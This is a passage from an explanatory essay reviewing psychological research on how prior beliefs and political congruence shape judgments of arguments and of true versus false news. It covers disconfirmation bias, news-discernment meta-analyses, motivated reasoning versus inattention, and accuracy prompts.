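The second experiment had 118 students, including some with no firm opinion. If strong beliefs get in the way of reasoning, these neutral students should have been better at spotting irrelevant reasons. They did slightly better on television violence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and there was essentially no difference on spanking. Neutral judges may therefore be fairer to the two sides without being better at spotting irrelevant reasons. How much the students cared about the topic also made little difference. In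 the first experiment, those who cared more about spanking rejected more of the arguments they disagreed with, but this didn't happen for television violence, or for either topic in the second experiment.

In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) gave liberals and conservatives syllogisms with conclusions that suited one side or the other. According to TherapyToronto's *Study looks at how ideological beliefs can affect ability to identify flawed logic*, participants judged 73% of the 16 syllogisms correctly. Each group was better at spotting flawed arguments for the other side's conclusions. A second study, with 1,489 people, found similar effects even though participants had some training in logic first. In a study that Stewart-Williams describes on his blog, Aspernäs, Erlandsson and Nilsson also found that political views affected how a nationally representative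 sample of 1,005 Swedes judged syllogisms.

Gampa and colleagues concluded that ideology impairs people's ability to recognize valid arguments for the other side and invalid arguments for their own. But, as with ordinary syllogisms, a shift in the acceptance threshold could produce both errors without any change in reasoning ability. In *When political ideology undermines logical reasoning*, Gampa suggests that people could use the bias by checking the arguments of those they disagree with. Opponents may well catch more bad arguments, but if only their threshold has shifted, they will also reject more good ones, so somebody still has to check whether each supposed flaw is real.

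### Searching memory for counter-arguments

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith tried to explain how people's beliefs affect their ratings of arguments. They started from a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the evidence for their own side more convincing.

In the *disconfirmation model*, a person who reads an argument automatically recalls related material, including her own opinion. If the argument fits her opinion, she takes it more or less at face value. If it conflicts with her opinion, she deliberately searches her memory for anything that counts against its premise or conclusion. She then rates the argument based on what she found and anything else she noticed.

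A simpler explanation is that people know more points in favor of their own side. They would then remember mostly material that supports their views whichever argument they read, but they would have no reason to remember more of it when they disagree with the argument. The disconfirmation model predicts that they will remember more of it when they disagree, and that they will spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs.

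In their first experiment, Edwards and Smith surveyed students at the University of Michigan and picked seven issues that divided them. Four to six weeks later, 54 students read two short arguments on each issue. For the death penalty, one argument supported abolition because innocent people might be sentenced to death, and the other opposed it because an executed person can never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith stressed that participants should judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise and ignore whether they agreed with it.

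On five of the seven issues, students with clear opinions rated the argument against their view about half as strong as the argument for it. They also spent significantly longer reading the opposing argument. They then had three minutes per issue to list any thoughts about one of the conclusions. Students who disagreed with the conclusion tended to list more thoughts than those who agreed (significantly more on three issues), and they listed significantly more arguments against it on five issues.

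The two issues where the predictions failed were the death sentence for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggested that students knew less about these issues and so had less urge to defend their opinions. Their own survey doesn't support this very well. On a four-point scale, students rated their knowledge of both issues at 2.48 on average, but they rated their knowledge of adoption by gay couples at only 2.50, and the ratings and reading times for that issue matched the model's predictions.

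The timing data are also weaker evidence than the ratings. When Edwards and Smith included students with moderate opinions, the link between belief and argument strength went in the predicted direction for all 14 arguments, but the link between belief and reading time did so for only nine. Wolfe and Kurby mention two later experiments on longer arguments in which belief rarely predicted reading time. Participants listed their thoughts after the ratings, in response to the conclusion alone. The lists show that people can think of many objections to a conclusion they dislike, but not that they had those objections in mind while rating the argument.

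Wolfe and Kurby found that people were no better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they disagreed with the conclusion, though we might expect extra scrutiny to help. This could still fit the disconfirmation model, because someone looking for reasons to reject a conclusion can find them whether the argument for it is good or bad. For example, an objection to capital punishment counts equally against a careful defense of it and a silly one.

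Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested another way memory could be involved. An argument we agree with might remind us of other supporting points, which we then credit to the argument. If so, people should later have trouble separating what they read from what they added, so they should correctly recognize more of the congenial statements they had seen but also wrongly "recognize" more congenial statements they hadn't. In a surprise memory test, this happened only for inconsistent arguments, where the full effect of belief was a quarter of a point on a six-point confidence scale. There was no consistent effect for good arguments, although belief had also affected people's ratings of them.

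### Votes on a debating site

Participants in these experiments read short texts written by researchers, and nothing depended on their ratings. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) instead studied an online debating site, where members debate and readers vote for the winner. Earlier computer analyses of such sites had tried to predict the winner from the debaters' language. But a debater may also win because the voters already agreed with her, and an analysis that ignores this could wrongly attribute her win to her wording.

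Durmus and Cardie therefore took the voters' political and religious ideology into account, and found that prior beliefs mattered more than language in predicting which debater a voter would side with. This suggests that the laboratory results aren't just a product of artificial tasks.

The debate votes are weaker evidence about how the effects of prior belief and argument quality compare in size. Researchers can easily record that a voter and a debater are both conservative, but measures of language capture only part of what makes an argument good. Some of belief's apparent advantage may therefore come from being easier to measure. Voters also choose which debates to read, so they may not resemble a panel selected to judge a dispute.

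### When is it reasonable to mark an argument down?

People who give lower ratings to arguments for conclusions they doubt aren't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose half of the studies on some question are so careful that they always get the right answer, and the other half are so careless that their results are no better than coin tosses. A new study reports that a policy works, and a reader can't tell which kind of study it is. If *p* is the chance she gave beforehand that the policy works, the rules of probability tell her that the chance the study is careful is now

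*p* / (*p* + ½).

A reader who started at 90% should be 64% confident that the study is a careful one. A reader who started at 10% should be only 17% confident. Neither needs a stake in the policy, and both are right to use what they already believed. But the doubtful reader can't ignore the study either. Her estimate that the policy works should rise from 10% to 25%, and if it stayed at 10% she would be making an error. (Whether people do move in such cases is a separate question, which comes up later.)

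Edwards and Smith defended their participants on similar grounds. Looking for a fallacy takes effort, so it makes sense to look only when there is a good chance of finding one, and a fallacy is more likely when the conclusion is improbable. Scientists do much the same when they check their equipment after a surprising result but not after an expected one. However, this leaves mistakes in the expected results undetected. A person who checks only the arguments she doubts may save effort each time but end up with many bad arguments for what she already believed.

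People can also reasonably disagree about how much evidence they have seen. Ten newspaper reports count for much less if nine copied the first. *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* (Young, Madsen and De-Wit, 2025) presents evidence that such disagreements could push people's opinions apart without any biased reasoning.

These defenses work only when the prior belief is relevant to the question. It is relevant to whether a study is trustworthy or an argument is convincing overall, and participants asked about something as vague as "quality" or "strength" may be answering those questions. But it is irrelevant to whether a syllogism is valid, and it should be irrelevant to Wolfe and Kurby's question too, since a remark about children commenting on television shows doesn't support the claim that television causes violence, however likely the claim is.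 Belief still shifted the threshold there, so at least part of the effect is an error.

In their third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann checked whether one side had received better arguments. Hedrih explains that the inconsistent arguments for the left and for the right used nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants still preferred the version whose conclusion favored their own side, so differences in the written evidence can't explain the preference. But two readers could give the same sentences different weight because of their other beliefs, so the result doesn't prove that either was unreasonable.

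The second experiment by Edwards and Smith compared people whose opinions were equally extreme but who differed in how strongly they felt. The 85 participants, students at Brown University, had similar scores on a test of facts about the death penalty. Among those who disagreed with the argument, the ones with strong feelings rated it lower and listed more objections. The improbability of the conclusion can't easily explain this, because both groups' opinions were equally extreme. The difference in ratings was small, but it suggests that emotion adds to the effect of prior belief. Those with strong feelings also restated the same objection in different words more often, which gave them no additional reason to reject the argument.

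Researchers can also ask people how probable they find the premises and the conclusion, and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that oil prices will rise, and a 90% chance that petrol prices will rise if they do. To be consistent, she must put the chance that petrol prices will rise at 72% or more (0.8 × 0.9). An answer of 40% would be an error even if her opinions about oil were sensible. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* applied this standard to "if... then" arguments. For most of them, people's answers were consistent more often than chance would predict, whether or not the premises were believable. Most inconsistent answers showed too little confidence in arguments with unbelievable premises.

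Someone can pass this test and still be a poor judge of what is true, because people can reason consistently from badly founded opinions. Edwards and Smith doubted that many people had reached their views on abortion or gay rights by careful reasoning.

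## Are welcome falsehoods believed more than unwelcome truths?

News stories can be plainly true or false, unlike most of the claims in the experiments on everyday arguments. Researchers can therefore compare how much people's belief in a story depends on whether it is true and how much on whether it suits them.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 publications, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. The participants rated the accuracy of true stories and of stories that fact-checkers had found to be false. They rated the true stories higher in 298 of the 303 results, by 1.12 standard deviations on average. If ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a true story would be higher than one of a false story about 79% of the time. But of the 42,074 people whose individual ratings were available, about 20% rated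 the true stories no higher than the false ones.

In 31 samples, researchers also varied whether the stories suited the participants' politics. This made no significant difference to discernment (0.08 standard deviations). But participants were 0.78 standard deviations more skeptical of stories that didn't suit their politics, whether true or false.

The 0.78 isn't directly comparable with the 1.12 because it combines changes in the ratings of true and false stories. Pfänder and Altay measured skepticism as the error for true stories (how far their ratings fall short of the top of the scale) minus the error for false stories (how far their ratings rise above the bottom). If a reader rates a true story and a false story 0.39 lower each, the first error grows by 0.39 and the second shrinks by 0.39, so measured skepticism rises by 0.78. Congruence therefore changed the rating of a single story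 by about 0.39 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect of truth.

By these figures, people would rate an unwelcome truth about 0.7 standard deviations above a welcome falsehood (1.12 − 0.39). The estimate is rough because the 1.12 comes from all the studies and the 0.78 only from those that varied congruence.

### An experiment with the opposite result

In *When Politics Trumps Truth* (2024), Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues found that people's belief in a headline depended more on whether it suited their politics than on whether it was true. In the 2020 experiment, Trump's supporters and opponents rated how likely the events in headlines were to be true, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 5 ("extremely likely"). All the political headlines were about Donald Trump, half of them favorable and half unfavorable. The true headlines were real, and the researchers invented the false ones,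 such as "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion". They explored the data from one sample of Americans, then tested preregistered predictions on a larger main sample.

In the main sample, participants rated true headlines 0.51 points above false ones, and headlines that matched their politics 1.17 points above those that conflicted with their politics. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* contrasts this with a 2021 review by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, which put the effect of truth at more than four times that of political congruence.

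The statistical model that Schwalbe and colleagues fitted to the ratings gives an average for each of the four kinds of headline.

| Kind of headline | Main sample | Exploratory sample |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent truth | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Congruent falsehood | 2.96 | 3.01 |
| Incongruent truth | 2.32 | 2.40 |
| Incongruent falsehood | 1.90 | 1.98 |

People in the main sample rated true headlines as more likely to be true than false ones, by 0.62 points when both were welcome and by 0.42 points when both were unwelcome. But they rated welcome false headlines about 0.65 points higher than unwelcome true ones. On average, they thought welcome false headlines were "reasonably likely" to be true and rated unwelcome true ones closer to "slightly likely".

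Schwalbe and colleagues also converted the ratings into verdicts, counting a 3 or more as "true", which lets us apply the crossover condition: welcome falsehoods win when the gap between the two acceptance thresholds exceeds truth sensitivity. The average d′ in the main sample was 0.34. The thresholds were about −0.37 for congruent headlines and 0.33 for incongruent ones, a gap of 0.70, so the condition holds by a factor of two. With these averages, a judge would accept about 57% of welcome falsehoods and 43% of unwelcome truths. (Each participant judged only eight political headlines, or about two of each kind. The usual correction for such small numbers pulls d′ and the thresholds towards zero, so the comparison between them is more reliable than their exact sizes.)

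In other data, people believe welcome falsehoods far less than unwelcome truths. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, asked 500 Americans whether each of 140 headlines was true. Participants correctly judged 79% of the true headlines and 81% of the false ones, with an average d′ of 1.82. On a smaller set of 64 headlines, balanced between the parties, Democrats' and Republicans' thresholds differed by only about 0.06 for pro-Democrat headlines and 0.17 for pro-Republican ones. Differences that small could make welcome falsehoods more believable than unwelcome truths only if people could barely tell true headlines from false ones.

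### Why do the ratios differ so much?

Much depends on how believable the false stories are. Schwalbe and colleagues wrote some plausible fakes and some outlandish ones, and the same people in the exploratory sample rated these and true headlines on one scale. Participants rated true headlines 0.84 points above the outlandish fakes, about the same as the congruence effect among those fakes (0.88 points). They rated true headlines only 0.14 points above the plausible fakes, while the congruence effect among those fakes was 1.20 points, more than eight times as large.

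The stories in Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis were probably easier to judge. The meta-analysis excluded nearly all studies with invented news, so the experiment on Trump headlines wouldn't have qualified. Most of the false stories came from fact-checking websites, and false news tends to be more surprising and sensational than true news, which may make it easier to spot. Three papers collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. In those studies, participants were worse than average at telling true from false and tended to believe too much.

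How partisan the stories are also matters. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, tried to represent political news as a whole. He collected about 775,000 items from Google News and 710 from fact-checking sites, then drew 40 at random from each collection, replacing any that weren't political or made no checkable claim. Of these 80 items, 49 were true and 31 were false. In the study, 1,393 Americans each rated the accuracy of eight items on a scale from 0 to 6.

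In Clemm von Hohenberg's models, truth had an effect of 0.86 points and congruence 0.14 for participants in the middle of the ideological scale. Congruence had its largest effect on the most liberal participants, but the models imply that even for them it was 0.56 points, compared with 1.13 for truth. He counted a story as congruent if it leaned a participant's way at all, so mildly slanted stories would have reduced the average effect of congruence. The headlines in the Schwalbe experiment, by contrast, were all about one of the most divisive politicians in the country, in a year when he was running for re-election.

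Researchers who pre-test headlines, as Gawronski, Ng and Luke did, can also change the ratio unintentionally. Removing easy headlines lowers d′, and removing mildly slanted ones widens the gap between thresholds, so both make a crossover more likely.

Even with the headlines fixed, the ratio of congruence's effect to truth's depends on how researchers calculate it. In Schwalbe and colleagues' exploratory sample, congruence changed ratings by 1.10 points and truth by 0.49, a ratio of about 2.2. But people differed more in how much congruence affected them (a standard deviation of 1.13 points) than in how much truth did (0.74). Dividing each effect by its standard deviation gives 0.98 and 0.67, a ratio of 1.5. In the main sample, the standardized ratio is about 1.4. The ratio also depends on what participants are asked, and when they rated how likely they were to share each story, the effect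 of congruence in the main sample was 3.7 times that of truth.

The response scale makes a difference too. Pfänder and Altay found an average discernment of 1.28 standard deviations in studies with four-point scales and 0.91 in those with yes-or-no answers. How researchers sort participants into political sides can also matter. Schwalbe and colleagues found a standardized congruence effect of 0.97 when they grouped people by their view of Trump and 0.82 when they grouped them by party.

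Stanford University mentions two other possible reasons why the Trump experiment disagreed with earlier work. Many earlier studies named the source of each story, which could have helped people spot the false ones. But Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference in discernment between studies that showed sources and those that didn't, and estimated discernment was slightly lower when sources were visible. The other possible reason is that Schwalbe and colleagues told participants the study was about memory and communication. People who know a study is about misinformation may pay more attention to accuracy than they normally would. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment got the same cover story, so we can't tell how much it mattered.

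The true and false headlines about Trump also differed in subject matter. All the true ones concerned his performance or policies as president, while nine of the twelve false ones concerned his personal character. Schwalbe and colleagues found that congruence had a larger effect on false headlines about performance than on those about character in the exploratory sample, but the difference was small and not significant in the main sample.

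The ratio of congruence's effect on belief to truth's effect therefore can't be a constant of human judgment. A ratio from one experiment can help predict how similar people will judge similar claims, but it may be badly wrong for different claims.

### Does congruence affect sensitivity?

Studies agree more consistently that congruence has a large effect on how readily people accept claims and little effect on how well they tell true ones from false ones. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* tested this outside the United States, using politicians' statements instead of headlines. In Argentina, 1,353 voters for one of the two main coalitions judged 30 statements, half of them true and half false according to a local fact-checking organization. Another 1,210 people rated how well each statement fitted the views of each coalition's voters.

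When a statement fits a voter's politics one standard deviation better, her acceptance threshold falls by 0.66 and her d′ rises by 0.08, the two effects mentioned earlier. (The researchers preregistered the threshold analysis, but the d′ analysis was exploratory.) Both numbers measure effects of congruence, so they don't show that congruence mattered eight times as much as truth.

The Argentine results imply a large gap between thresholds. Suppose a voter judges a false statement that fits her politics one standard deviation better than average, and a true statement that fits one standard deviation worse. She would be more likely to believe the false one unless her average d′ was above about 1.3. Some of the effect may come from the speaker, since participants saw each politician's name, position and photograph. The sample also wasn't representative of Argentine voters. Its average age was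 58, and the researchers recruited some participants through the comment sections of news websites.

The small improvement in d′ also appeared in the Trump experiment, where d′ was about 0.39 for congruent headlines and 0.29 for incongruent ones. People may know more about stories that suit them. But a higher d′ doesn't guarantee more correct answers, because a judge who believes almost anything favorable to her party will get most of the false stories that favor it wrong, even if her d′ is high.

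### Is rejecting unwelcome truths the larger error?

A gap between thresholds could mean that people believe welcome claims too readily, doubt unwelcome ones too readily, or both. Gawronski and his colleagues argue that excessive doubt is the larger problem, and Pfänder and Altay agree. In their meta-analysis, average skepticism was −0.20 for congruent news, which wasn't significantly different from zero, and 0.58 for incongruent news. They conclude that people are excessively skeptical of news they disagree with but not especially gullible about news they agree with.

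Most efforts against misinformation try to make people more suspicious. If the main error is rejecting unwelcome truths, extra suspicion could make people's beliefs less accurate. Pfänder and Altay also point out that people see far more true news than false news, so even a modest tendency to reject true news could do more harm than occasionally believing false news.

However, the result depends on where the zero point is set. If everyone rated every story, true or false, 0.19 standard deviations higher, both skepticism scores would fall by 0.38, to −0.58 for congruent news and 0.20 for incongruent news. Gullibility about welcome stories would look like the larger error, although the congruence effect would be the same.

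Ordinary differences between studies are large enough to do this. Studies with four-point scales had an average skepticism score of 0.51, while those with seven-point scales averaged about zero, a difference equivalent to 0.25 standard deviations in the rating of each story. Studies that showed headlines with a picture and introductory text also found more skepticism than those that showed the headline alone. The scores for congruent and incongruent news may therefore reflect the format of the studies as much as their participants.

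Schwalbe and colleagues concluded that resistance to unwelcome truths was stronger than susceptibility to welcome falsehoods, because in their main sample congruence changed ratings of true headlines by 1.27 points and ratings of false ones by 1.07. But this 0.20-point gap also means that truth made 0.20 points more difference among congruent headlines than among incongruent ones. That could happen if people were slightly better at judging stories they like, without any special resistance to unwelcome truths.

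A better test would compare partisans' ratings with those of people who don't care which side a story favors. The exploratory sample included 63 people who neither supported nor opposed Trump, and they gave both favorable and unfavorable headlines an average of about 2.5. Partisans gave welcome headlines an average of 3.28 and unwelcome ones 2.18. They therefore rated welcome headlines about 0.8 points higher than the neutral judges did and unwelcome ones about 0.3 points lower, the reverse of what the argument predicts. This evidence is weak, because there were few neutral judges and they may have differed from partisans in other ways, such as how much news they followed, but it is enough to leave the question open. Pfänder and Altay suggest that future studies use neutral stories as a baseline.

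### Do liberals and conservatives differ?

Several studies have found that American conservatives are worse than liberals at telling true news from false. Garrett and Bond followed 1,204 adults from January to June 2019. Every two weeks, according to Ohio State University, the researchers picked ten true and ten false viral political stories and asked participants to assess statements about them. Garrett and Bond attributed conservatives' lower accuracy partly to the supply of false stories.

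Dobbs and colleagues also found that Republicans had a lower d′ than Democrats. In their full set of headlines, 54 of the 70 false ones favored Republicans, so a Republican who believed everything good about her party would have made many more mistakes than a Democrat who did the same. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the balanced set of 64 headlines. Democrats still did better, both on headlines that favored their own party and on those that favored Republicans. The supply of false stories can't fully explain that result, though headlines with the same political slant might still differ in how familiar they are to each side.

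Clemm von Hohenberg's results from a random sample were more mixed. He estimated that truth raised belief by 1.13 points among the most liberal participants and by 0.6 among the most conservative. But liberals were also more affected by whether a story suited their politics, and he found no clear effect of this among the most conservative. Both differences between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear when he used subsets of the stories in which the true and false ones had a similar political slant.

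He also reanalyzed a well-known experiment in which Clinton supporters had been more discerning than Trump supporters about 12 true and 12 false headlines. He repeatedly dropped a third of the headlines at random while keeping the set balanced. Democrats were significantly more discerning in only 49% of the reduced sets, so whether researchers found a difference between the parties could depend on which headlines they chose.

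Researchers agree even less about which side is more partisan. Dobbs and colleagues found that Republicans were more willing than Democrats to believe pro-Republican headlines, but that Democrats were, if anything, too skeptical of headlines that favored their own party. They recommend replicating this result before drawing firm conclusions, and it conflicts with Clemm von Hohenberg's finding about liberals. In the Trump experiment, both supporters and opponents believed welcome falsehoods more than unwelcome truths. The standardized difference was 0.46 for both groups in the main sample, and 0.37 for supporters and 0.52 for opponents in the exploratory sample. When Schwalbe and colleagues compared supporters and opponents with equally strong views, Trump supporters with moderate or strong views seemed more biased overall, though not on every measure.

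To explore how the supply of false stories affects each side, Clemm von Hohenberg simulated what would happen if people mostly read news that leaned their way. Each side was given the 40 stories that leaned most towards it and ten from the other side. Liberals' discernment fell slightly, because more of the false stories they saw now suited their politics. But liberals saw fewer false stories than conservatives did, about 14 on average compared with 25.

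## Does the bias come from motivated reasoning or from inattention?

People may favor welcome claims because they think hard in order to defend their side, or because they hardly think at all.

According to the *motivated reasoning* account, people use their reasoning ability to protect their group and their place in it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why this can make sense for an individual. A citizen who is wrong about climate change does almost no harm, because her vote and shopping barely affect the climate. But if she disagrees with her friends about it, she may lose their trust. People who reason well have the same incentive to agree with their friends, and they are better at finding evidence that their friends are right. More thinking should therefore increase the congruence effect.

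Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have defended the *inattention* account, which holds that people believe false news because they judge it too quickly. Someone in a hurry can accept a false story or reject a true one, regardless of which party the story favors. More thinking should therefore make people more accurate about both welcome and unwelcome stories.

### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's *numeracy*, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then showed her a table of results from an invented study. Some of the tables were about whether a new cream helped people with skin rashes. Here is a table of the same kind with simplified numbers:

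| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 100 |
| Did not use the cream | 80 | 20 |

The cream seems to do harm, because only 67% of the people who used it got better, compared with 80% of those who didn't use it. It is easy to conclude from the raw counts that the cream works, because the 200 users who got better outnumber both the 100 users who didn't and the 80 non-users who did.

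Other participants saw a table about whether crime had gone up or down in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Each table had two versions with the column headings swapped, so the right answer suited liberals in one gun table and conservatives in the other.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Among those in the top tenth for numeracy, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% were right about guns. Political views made no meaningful difference to answers about the cream, but with the gun tables, numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics.

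Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who answered three numeracy questions correctly with people who answered seven. The less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited them than when it didn't. For the more numerate partisans, this gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so it could be as small as four.

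Kahan and colleagues propose that people stop at the tempting answer if they like it and look again if they don't. Looking again helps only those numerate enough to find the right answer. This resembles Edwards and Smith's disconfirmation model, in which people search for objections mostly when they dislike a conclusion.

The wider gap doesn't mean that numeracy made partisans worse judges. Let H be the share of people who choose the welcome answer when it is right, and FA the share who choose it when it is wrong. Then

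partisan gap = H − (1 − FA) = H + FA − 1

average accuracy = ½ × (H + 1 − FA)

Numeracy raised H by roughly 20 points and left FA roughly unchanged, which widens the gap by about 20 points and raises accuracy by about 10. The more numerate partisans were therefore more polarized than the less numerate, but also more often right.

Kahan and colleagues measured numeracy and did not assign it, so numerate people may have differed in other ways, such as following politics more closely and feeling surer about gun control. Someone who is already confident that gun bans reduce crime has a good reason to double-check a table that seems to show the opposite, even if she has no loyalty to protect.

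The central finding also failed to replicate in a large study. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, gave a nationally representative sample similar tables about several divisive issues. Participants again did better when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants did better whether or not the answer suited them, and their partisan gap was no wider. Rand is one of the main defenders of the inattention account, but the sample was larger and more representative than the original one. The congruence effect therefore seems more dependable than the claim that skilled reasoners show more of it.

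### Lazy, not biased?

In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand compared people's judgments of real and fake news with their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People who scored higher were better at telling real news from fake, even when the news suited their politics. If careful thinkers used their ability to defend their side, they should have been more easily fooled by fake news that favored it.

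These results are only correlations. Gawronski and colleagues point out that reflective people may check facts more often in daily life and so know more about the news before a study begins. In that case, getting less reflective people to think harder during the study wouldn't help them tell true claims from false ones.

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) directly tested the effect of thinking. Participants gave a first answer about each headline under time pressure and while holding something else in memory, and could then take their time to reconsider it. Reconsidering reduced their belief in false headlines but not in true ones.

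In signal detection theory, this pattern is both an improvement in truth sensitivity (d′) and a rise in the acceptance threshold. For example, a judge might keep accepting 60% of true headlines but cut her acceptance of false ones from 40% to 30%. Her d′ would rise from 0.51 to 0.78, making her more discerning, and her threshold would rise from 0 to 0.14, making her slightly more skeptical.

It isn't clear what participants noticed when they took longer. Each headline appeared with its outlet's name, the confound described earlier, so some participants may have paid more attention to the source.

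### What extra thinking changes

Gawronski and colleagues used their 60 headlines without sources to measure how thinking affects d′ and the gap between thresholds. Half of the 730 participants had to give their first reaction within seven seconds. The others could take as long as they liked and were told to read carefully and think about their answer. Within each group, some judged whether the headlines were true and the rest said whether they would share them online.

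Having time to think made people who were judging truth slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones (higher d′), as the inattention account predicts. It did not significantly change their partisan bias, measured as the gap between their thresholds for congruent and incongruent headlines.

The experiment tested only a small increase in thinking. People with unlimited time took about four minutes longer to finish the study, or roughly four extra seconds per headline. That may be too little time to construct much of a defense of one's party, so longer deliberation could still widen the gap.

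Still, the result helps explain why the two camps disagreed. Pennycook and Rand had expected partisan bias to make people less discerning about welcome news than about unwelcome news. They found that people were, if anything, more discerning about welcome news, and concluded that partisan bias doesn't explain why people believe fake news. Gawronski and colleagues define partisan bias as a lower threshold for judging welcome news true, which is compatible with any level of discernment. Batailler and colleagues applied this definition to Pennycook and Rand's data and found a large gap between the thresholds for welcome and unwelcome news. People with higher reflection scores had a higher d′, but the gap between their thresholds was no smaller.

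Inattention can therefore explain some of people's difficulty in telling true claims from false ones, but not why they accept welcome claims more readily.

The threshold gap predicts belief in welcome falsehoods more strongly than d′ does. Gawronski and colleagues combined their four experiments (2,423 participants in total) and used each person's answers to half of the headlines to predict their answers to the other half. A threshold gap one standard deviation larger predicted about 0.4 standard deviations more belief in welcome falsehoods, while the same increase in d′ predicted a decrease of less than 0.1. A larger gap also predicted less belief in unwelcome falsehoods, since someone who rejects every unwelcome headline correctly rejects the false ones.

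In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, by contrast, Hubeny and colleagues found that neither low d′ nor the threshold gap was clearly more important in predicting belief in welcome falsehoods about COVID-19 vaccines. When they used one half of the claims for the prediction, the coefficients were −0.30 for d′ and 0.54 for the threshold gap. When they used the other half, the coefficients were −0.58 and 0.23.

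### Do reminders about accuracy help?

According to the inattention account, people can tell true news from false but don't think about truth when they decide what to share. If that is right, a simple reminder to think about truth should help. Researchers call such reminders *accuracy prompts*.

People seem to ignore truth when deciding what to share. In the first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, participants who judged whether headlines were true did much better than chance, but those who said whether they would share the same headlines were about as willing to share false ones as true ones.

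van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, review the evidence on accuracy prompts. In an analysis by researchers who had developed the method, prompts improved the quality of what people said they would share, but the average effect was small and some of the studies found none. Several prompts in quick succession worked better than one. In a field study on Twitter, a prompt improved the quality of the news sources people shared over the next 24 hours, but in another study the effect seemed to wear off after a few headlines.

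Replications have also had mixed results. One attempt to repeat an experiment on COVID-19 headlines failed at first and found a small effect after the researchers collected more data. Another study found no effect on American conservatives or supporters of the Spanish far right. If those groups were merely inattentive, a reminder should have helped them too. (One author of the consensus statement, Jay Van Bavel, is a leading proponent of the view that people protect beliefs central to their identity.)

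Gawronski and colleagues tested an unusually strong prompt in an experiment with 569 people. Half of them had to judge whether each headline was true just before saying whether they would share it. The table converts the experiment's average d′ and thresholds back into approximate sharing rates.

| Kind of headline | Shared without the prompt | Shared with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent truth | 39% | 18% |
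| Congruent falsehood | 37% | 14% |
| Incongruent truth | 12% | 7% |
| Incongruent falsehood | 12% | 7% |

The prompt mainly made people share less of everything. It cut the sharing of both welcome falsehoods and welcome truths by more than half. Among the welcome headlines that people would share, the proportion of false ones fell only from about 49% to 45%.

The prompt also reduced the gap between the sharing thresholds from 0.88 to 0.48. Gawronski and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't affect the gap, so attention may matter more for partisan sharing than they thought. The prompt was no less effective for Republicans than for Democrats, unlike in some earlier research.

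However, inattention can't be the only reason people share false stories. Participants who got the prompt had just judged whether each headline was true, with a d′ of about 0.56. Seconds later, their d′ for decisions to share the same headlines was 0.15 for welcome headlines and 0.03 for unwelcome ones. They presumably had other reasons for sharing, such as showing which side they were on.

Accuracy prompts probably help someone less when her job is to decide which claim is true, because the question already directs her attention to accuracy. When participants in this experiment judged truth, they still showed the 0.80 threshold gap mentioned earlier.

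### Who has the largest threshold gap?

If the gap between thresholds comes from people's wish to protect their identity, it should grow when they feel threatened. If it comes from confidence in their prior beliefs, it should grow when they feel sure of themselves.

Gawronski and colleagues tested both predictions with 751 people, who first ranked values such as friendship, creativity and a sense of humor. One group then wrote about why their top value mattered to them, which tends to make people feel better about themselves and more confident. The other group wrote about a time they had failed to live up to it. The exercise changed people's feelings and confidence as intended but had no detectable effect on the threshold gap.

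The exercise raised both confidence and good feelings, whose effects could have canceled each other out. Gawronski and colleagues had planned an exploratory analysis to check this. When judging truth, participants who were more confident in their views had a larger gap. Those who felt better about themselves may have had a smaller one, but that result was not statistically significant. Neither confidence nor good feelings was related to the gap in sharing decisions.

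Confidence had shown a similar pattern in the first experiment. About 77% of participants thought they were better than average at recognizing made-up news. Those who rated their ability higher had a higher d′ but also a larger threshold gap. They could be useful judges when they have no leaning on a question and less reliable when they do.

These results fit the idea that people reject unwelcome claims because they trust what they already believe. But the results are correlational, so confidence might be an effect of the bias, since someone who dismisses every unwelcome story as false rarely finds a reason to doubt herself.

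Hubeny and colleagues looked for other traits that might predict the gap. They gave 15 measures of personality and thinking style to 274 Americans who judged political headlines and 222 mostly British participants who judged claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In both studies, people who were better at telling true claims from false ones (those with a higher d′) tended to score higher on cognitive reflection (correlations of 0.30 and 0.32) and on *actively open-minded thinking*, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views (0.28 and 0.37). People drawn to conspiracy theories, or who found randomly generated nonsense profound, tended to have a lower d′. These results fit the inattention account's explanation of why some people have a higher d′ than others.

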